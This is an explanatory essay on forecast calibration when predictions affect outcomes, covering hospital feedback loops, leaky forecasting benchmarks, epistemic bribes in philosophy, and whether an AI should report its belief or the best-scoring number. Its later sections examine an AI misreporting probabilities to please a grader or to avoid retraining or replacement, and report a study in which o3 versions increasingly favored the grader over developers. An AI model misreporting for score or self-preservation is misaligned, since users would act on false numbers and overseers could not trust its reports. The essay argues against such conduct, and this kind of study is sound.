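Random predictions can do harm, for example by leading a doctor to believe that a very sick patient is safe. Small random changes are easier to justify. If an alarm sounds above 30%, a hospital could randomly report 29% or 31% for patients whose estimated risk is 30%. Each report differs from the estimate by only one point, but the two groups get different treatment. A difference in their outcomes would show that the report has an effect, but it wouldn't excuse a reporter who knew about the response and could have accounted for it.

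When applicants respond to a model by copying safe borrowers, the mix of people who apply changes. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for such cases. The evaluator temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern and reverses the pattern at regular intervals. If people are responding to the predictions, the groups with favorable predictions should grow until the reversal and then lose their advantage. An outside trend is unlikely to follow this schedule.

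In simulations with 100,000 cases each, the test's false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20%, although its significance level was 1%, so a positive result needs confirmation. The test is also expensive, because a lender would have to base real decisions on an arbitrary pattern.

### Cheaper evidence from hospitals

A hospital that can't withhold alarms might check its model only on patients who received no extra treatment. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, explain why this can mislead. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of a complication. Half of them look ill and have a 60% risk, and the other half look well and have a 20% risk. If doctors treat everyone who looks ill, only 20% of the untreated patients have the complication, and the model appears to overstate the risk by 20 percentage points.

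Feng and colleagues identify two conditions under which the untreated patients are still informative. The first is that treated and untreated patients with the same forecast and recorded features would be equally at risk without treatment. The second allows doctors to use information that isn't in the records, as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time. The hospital then can't tell whether 40% was right to begin with, but if the rate among untreated patients with that forecast rises from 20% to 30%, it can tell that something has changed.

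Randomizing the treatment removes the bias but doesn't always detect errors faster. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated a model that predicts whether patients will return to the hospital within 30 days. Clinicians could schedule an early follow-up appointment or do nothing more. Randomization helped detect errors in predictions for patients with an appointment, because it gave more patients appointments. It slowed the detection of errors for patients without an appointment, who were more common when clinicians chose. A method that ignored treatment was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm and sometimes among the slowest.

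### When the question itself is a clue

The hardest cases are when someone used the answers to select the questions, but the reporter could have noticed. The fact that a question was asked is evidence, as with the question about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday, so a truthful report has to take it into account.

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting benchmark, and at least 10% in another, had answers that followed from the fact that someone could already grade the questions.

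Questions written from news reports reveal their answers in a different way, through their specific details. One benchmark asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Almost nobody would ask this unless something of the kind had happened. To offset this, the benchmark included altered versions of such questions with the opposite answer, but even weak classifiers could exceed 80% accuracy on its yes-or-no questions.

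A reporter who uses these clues is truthful, but the score then partly measures skill at guessing how the test was made. To measure forecasting alone, Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which the evaluator could already verify every possible answer.

A model that doesn't know its questions were chosen to fool it may be overconfident at first, but its confidence should fall as it learns of its mistakes. Suppose a model is right on 90% of ordinary questions but only 20% of those from a test designed to fool models like it, and it assigns a 5% chance to taking such a test. Its honest confidence in its first answer is 86.5%. If it learns that this answer was wrong, the chance that it is taking the hard test rises to about 30%, and its confidence in the next answer should fall to 69%. Its confidence should be 36% after two mistakes in a row and about 23% after three. If it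 still reports 90% after ten straight mistakes, it is miscalibrated, even if the questions were chosen to fool it.

If the reporter gets no feedback and the questions look ordinary, 86.5% remains the truthful report throughout the test, even though only 20% of the answers are right. Whether this gap is excusable therefore depends on what the reporter could have learned. Evaluators can check whether a simple classifier can tell the filtered questions from ordinary ones by their wording. If it can, the reporter had access to the same clue.

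Evaluators can also tell the reporter how they chose the questions and ask again. The reporter lacked information if its confidence falls to about the right level, and is miscalibrated if its confidence hardly changes. This test takes almost no effort, but a model might lower every number just because it was told the questions are hard. To rule this out, evaluators can use both random and filtered questions, describe each set accurately, and check that confidence falls only on the filtered ones.

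### An excuse for every bad score

Any reporter with a bad record can easily claim that the environment was hostile. If evaluators accept this claim without proof, no record can count against anyone. The reporter, or the company that sells it, benefits most from the excuse, so someone else should keep the records and run the tests.

Timing alone rules out many excuses for poor calibration. A forecast can't have changed an event if nobody read it before the event was settled, and an examiner can't have filtered questions by their answers if the list was final before the answers existed. Evaluators can check this if they record when each question, report and outcome became known, and to whom.

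Whoever offers the excuse should also make a specific prediction before the evaluator runs an experiment. "The questions were unfair" is compatible with any result, but an experiment could disprove "On a random sample, 80% of the answers given a probability of 80% will be right." The prediction should include the size of the effect, because a real trap may explain only a small part of the gap. Known mistakes in Humanity's Last Exam, for example, accounted for only about a fifth of GPT-5.2's calibration error.

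Small experiments tend to miss miscalibration. Suppose a reporter gives 80% as the probability of being right on each of 20 randomly sampled questions. A standard test at the 5% level detects overconfidence only if 12 or fewer answers are right, so a reporter who is right just 65% of the time would pass 60% of such tests. With 100 questions, that reporter would pass only about 6% of them. Before treating a random sample as proof of a trap, the evaluator should check that the result is precise enough to rule out the original gap.

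Running many experiments raises the chance of a false positive. If the environment doesn't respond to the reports, but each of five independent experiments has a 5% chance of finding that it does, there is a 23% chance that at least one will seem to excuse the reporter's miscalibration. The reporter should have to name the supposed trap before testing begins, so that the evaluator can choose the one experiment that would reveal it.

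An evaluator who makes allowance for an adaptive trap when a score is bad must make the same allowance when a score is good, because a test made of past mistakes rewards underconfidence. A developer who attributes a bad result on such a test to filtering can't consistently advertise a good result on it.

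## Whether an AI should report its belief or the best-scoring number

Suppose an AI knows that the probability it believes will score badly and that a different number will score well. Philosophers have debated a similar problem about belief since 2013. They ask what a person should believe when the belief itself affects what is true.

### Beliefs that change the facts

*The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein, 2017) discusses two cases from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. In one, Bob wants to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence, so every level of confidence is a fixed point. But some levels are more accurate than others. At confidence x, the expected Brier penalty is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

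In the other case, Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − x/2, where x is her confidence that the first child is there. If she believes her eyes, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. If she persuades herself that nobody is there, all ten will come out, and she can predict this with certainty. Her expected total penalty for the eleven children is

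(1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²,

which is 2.5 if she believes her eyes and 1 if she doesn't. Philosophers call this an *epistemic bribe*, because Emily gains accuracy on ten questions by accepting an obvious falsehood on another.

Michael Caie added cases where holding a belief makes it false. In Carr's version, from *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, a person's handstand succeeds exactly when their confidence in success is 50% or less. This is almost the snow game, with a belief in place of the forecast. If the person's probabilities for success and failure must add up to 100%, the most accurate choice is 50% for each. Assigning 50% to success and 0% to failure is more accurate still, even though the two total only 50%.

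| Case | Belief that seems reasonable | Penalty | Most accurate belief to adopt | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's leap | 50% | 0.25 | 0% or 100% | 0 |
| Emily and the children | 100% for the visible child, 50% for each of the others | 2.5 | 0% for the visible child, 100% for each of the others | 1 |
| Self-defeating handstand | 50% success, 50% failure | 0.5 | 50% success, 0% failure | 0.25 |

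### Arguments for taking the trade

If accuracy is all that matters in a belief, the beliefs on the right are better, and anyone who refuses them is knowingly ending up farther from the truth. According to Carr, Greaves accepts this for cases like Bob's, and Caie accepts it even for the handstand. But Greaves regards Emily's bribe as a serious problem for the whole approach.

Caie, in *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, compares the approach with consequentialism in ethics, which judges acts by their results. If a simple theory gives sensible answers in most ordinary cases, its odd conclusions might be discoveries rather than refutations. Richard Pettigrew goes further and tries to explain why taking a bribe seems wrong. According to Roth (2026), in *You should believe and desire what would be best*, Pettigrew argues that we usually judge beliefs by whether the evidence supports them,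 which is a good rule of thumb but fails when someone offers a bribe.

Roth doubts that our intuitions follow this rule. Suppose all the evidence shows that your friend Artie is a murderer, but you don't yet believe it. The evidence then supports the statement "Artie is the murderer and I don't believe it", yet it would be absurd to believe it. Berker (2013) objects to the trades themselves, arguing that a theory which derives what we should believe from the value of true beliefs will justify implausible trade-offs, as similar theories in ethics do.

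Caie also sees a wider problem with comparing beliefs by their expected results, which is that people often can't conceive of the ways those results could depend on the belief. Some of the expected values are then undefined, and the theory permits every belief, forbids every belief or doesn't determine whether any belief is permitted.

### Arguments for refusing it

Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, argue that the bribe doesn't even make Emily more accurate, because eleven propositions are too few to measure her accuracy. If she denies that the first child is there, she must also deny "the first child and the second child are both outside", which is true. There are 2,048 possible combinations of children outside, and after taking the bribe Emily is certain of a wrong one. She is therefore completely wrong about half the propositions that can be built from the eleven.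 Her average Brier penalty over all of them is 0.5, compared with about 0.25 if she refuses the bribe.

This reply doesn't defeat every bribe, as Joyce and Weatherson concede. Suppose the evidence gives the first child a 50% chance of being there, and Emily can learn exactly what the other ten will do by lowering her confidence to 25%. Her expected average penalty over all the propositions then falls from 0.25 to about 0.16. The reply is also little help to an AI taking a test, because examiners score a fixed list of questions and ignore the combinations. Joyce and Weatherson mention that meteorologists commonly score rain forecasts this way, one day at a time.

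Konek and Levinstein accept that taking the bribe leads to a better outcome, but they distinguish a belief from the act of adopting it. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he bought, but if the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the detective's record, so we should judge it by how well it fits the world, whereas adopting a belief is an act, which we judge by its effects.

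Taking the bribe is then an effective act for someone who cares only about accuracy, but it leaves Emily with an irrational belief. She still has conclusive evidence that the child is there, so by her own best estimate a belief that all eleven children are outside would be more accurate than hers. Bob is in a better position because his confidence, whatever it is, matches his chance of success, so he has no reason to prefer another number.

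Roth objects that under this theory, Emily should choose a belief that she shouldn't have. The theory also seems to allow the belief about Artie, which fits the evidence until you adopt it. Carr criticizes Joyce's earlier version of the distinction with the example of a handstand whose chance of success equals the person's confidence. Being certain of success isn't wrong once the certainty has made it true. The person can be criticized only for becoming certain without evidence, and a theory can't recommend that step for its accuracy and also count it as a mistake.

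Carr's own solution gives up the idea that rational belief aims at accuracy. On this view, belief should follow the evidence, and learning that your confidence determines your chance of success gives you no more reason to expect success than failure. Being 50% confident is therefore at least permissible. It would be strange if the same evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between.

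Carr admits that this solution has a drawback. Philosophers have tried to derive the rules of rational belief from the goal of accuracy, but their proofs hold the facts fixed while the belief varies, as does the proof that the Brier score is proper. When beliefs affect the facts, the proofs can support a belief that the person knows will be less accurate than another. Carr therefore thinks the rules need a different justification, which nobody has yet supplied.

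Roth suggests judging a belief by how good it would be if you held it, ignoring any good it does for your other beliefs. Under this rule, Emily must refuse the bribe, because her belief about the visible child would be false. The rule is close to the standard for a truthful forecast of a bank run, which must be correct once it is published.

An example from Carr shows where that standard might fail for beliefs. Suppose that being 79% confident of success makes the chance of success 79%, while any other level of confidence makes the chance differ from that confidence by 50 percentage points. Only 79% confidence would match the chance, but nothing in the evidence points to 79%. A *report* of 79% would still be hard to fault, because it would tell readers the correct chance.

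### Believing one number and saying another

Emily's children read her mind, but the snow adversary and the threatening examiner see only what the reporter says, so an AI facing either of them can get the better score without believing anything false. Someone might agree with Carr that beliefs should follow the evidence and still announce a number chosen for its score. The objection to announcing that number has to rest on what we owe its readers.

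*Cogito and Moore* (Barnett, 2023) separates belief even from judgment. If a judgment is a mental act, like silently asserting something to yourself, it can be rational to judge against your evidence, but on that view judgments don't cause or constitute beliefs.

Researchers can sometimes measure the difference between a language model's belief and its report, as Tran did when users talked Qwen out of correct answers. But training on reports may change beliefs too. A developer who rewards a report of 0% can't tell from the report alone whether the model has only learned to report 0% or has also come to believe it.

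### The case for the best-scoring number

The evaluator chose the score, so a reporter who maximizes it is arguably doing what the evaluator asked. This argument is strongest when everyone knows the numbers aren't statements of belief, as with a dealer's bid and ask prices. It is much weaker when the evaluator asked for a probability and added the score only to encourage an honest answer, as Brier did.

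Another argument for reporting the best-scoring number is that if an honest model scores poorly, the developer may retrain it to misreport or replace it with a model that does. Users would then get false numbers anyway, so one false report might seem justified if it keeps an honest forecaster in place.

The same reasoning would justify a model in deceiving its developer about anything to avoid correction. The false report also hides a fault in the score that the developer could otherwise fix. And the argument was meant to protect an honest forecaster, but a forecaster that misreports whenever honesty threatens its position is no longer honest.

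### The case for honesty

People act on the number, so if a newspaper published the best-scoring forecast of a bank run, the depositors would bear the loss. The score is also a stand-in for what the evaluator wants, usually forecasts that help people make decisions. When a false number scores better, a higher score no longer indicates a better forecast.

Another worry is that misreporting could spread to other tasks. To gain from false reports, a model has to work out which reports the grader rewards and when those differ from the truth. The same skill would raise its score on any other task with an imperfect grader.

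The threatening examiner offers something like Emily's bribe, because a false 0% on the first question makes all 99 later outcomes 0. If each event is a patient's death, the false report saves about 50 of the next 99 patients. If each event is a patient's recovery, the same false report gets the same score, but none of the next 99 patients recovers, though about half would have if the report had been honest.

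The score therefore can't justify the lie. Saving 50 lives might, but then the reporter should tell whoever runs the exam that it puts the first patient's risk at 50% and that entering 0% would prevent all the later deaths. If they agree, it can enter 0% without misleading them. The choice is hardest when the reporter can't explain itself to anyone. Many people would then enter 0% to save the patients, and they are hard to blame, but their reason has nothing to do with accuracy.

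In the snow game, no forecast is truthful, so honesty gives no reason to choose one number over another. A forecast of 50% gets the best Brier score and keeps the day dry, but a farmer who needs snow might prefer 0%, which makes it snow. The reporter can still be honest by explaining how the adversary will respond to each forecast. If the rules require a number, the reporter can honestly give 50% with this explanation, but presenting it as an ordinary forecast would be misleading.

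### Between lying and losing silently

Disclosing the conflict is usually the best first step, because the evaluator can then fix the scoring. The reporter can give both its belief and the number that scores best, and label each. This fails if the environment also reacts to the stated belief, because an adversary who reads an estimate of 30% can make that wrong too.

*Conditional forecasts*, such as the hospital's "40% without treatment, 20% with it", work well when the reporter knows how people might respond, but the evaluator has to accept more than one number.

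*Ranges* are better suited to expressing ignorance. Some philosophers recommend suspending judgment about a self-defeating proposition, and a range of probabilities is one way to express this. If a newspaper doesn't know how depositors will react to its forecast, a range may be its most honest answer. In the hospital, "20% to 40%" would be correct but would leave out the useful fact that the chance depends on treatment. In the snow game, only a range from 0% to 100% is certain to contain the true chance, and that range gives the reader no information. The ordinary Brier score also applies only to single numbers, so someone would have to convert a range to one before scoring it.

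*Abstaining* avoids a false statement, but silence can influence people too. If a newspaper publishes a forecast for every sound bank and none for a shaky one, depositors will soon learn that a missing forecast means a bank is shaky. Abstaining also lets reporters improve their average scores by skipping uncertain events. Suppose half the events have a 95% chance and half have a 50% chance. A truthful reporter who answers everything has an average Brier penalty of about 0.15, while one who skips the second half averages about 0.05. Evaluators should therefore publish how often a reporter abstained and ask for the reason each time.

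### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document on how its Claude models should think and behave, says Claude should be calibrated and should not convey more or less confidence than it has. It rules out even white lies, a stricter standard than many people set for themselves. Under these rules, Claude should tell the threatening examiner 50%.

The honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, not to statements that both sides understand are not Claude's own view, such as a persuasive essay a user requested. An entry of 0% would arguably be exempt if the examiner knew it was only the best-scoring number, but a 0% without explanation would not. The constitution also asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, and not to undermine its developer's ability to correct or retrain it. This rules out misreporting to avoid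 being replaced.

Under OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, models must not mislead users, either by making false statements or by deliberately leaving out information that would change the user's understanding. They should also express uncertainty when this would affect what the user does. A model that gave the best-scoring number without saying so would therefore break these rules, even if it never claimed to believe the number.

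The 2025 text of the Model Spec ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order is sensible for users, but it doesn't determine whether a model that is 60% sure should hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. A training score has to put numbers on those differences, and poorly chosen numbers can reward the confidence that the document discourages.

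### What training rewards

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common tests reward a model for sounding surer than it is. Most of the prominent benchmarks it examines give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer therefore has an expected score of 0.1 points if it guesses and zero if it says "I don't know". Over 1,000 such questions, guessing earns about 100 points and produces about 900 false answers. The grading alone creates this incentive, even if the environment doesn't adapt to the model's answers.

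They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering, which is positive only if p is above 75%. Below that, "I don't know" scores better. Like the Brier score, this protects only the answer to a single question. If every "I don't know" led the examiner to ask harder questions, bluffing could pay again.

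In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for the broader habit of pleasing the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored.

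The run included no safety training, so the result doesn't show how often released models would do the same. But the models applied their preference for the grader to wishes that the researchers had only just taught them about, which makes the worry about spreading more concrete. Such a model might give the threatening examiner 0% even if no one had trained it to lie about probabilities.

Ordinary forecasting tests would be unlikely to reveal whether a model reports its belief or the best-scoring number. Under a proper score, when nothing reacts to the reports, the two numbers are the same, so an honest model and a model that reports whatever number scores best give the same answers. To distinguish them, a developer has to set up a case where the two numbers differ, explain the rules to the model, and see which number it enters and whether it mentions the conflict.
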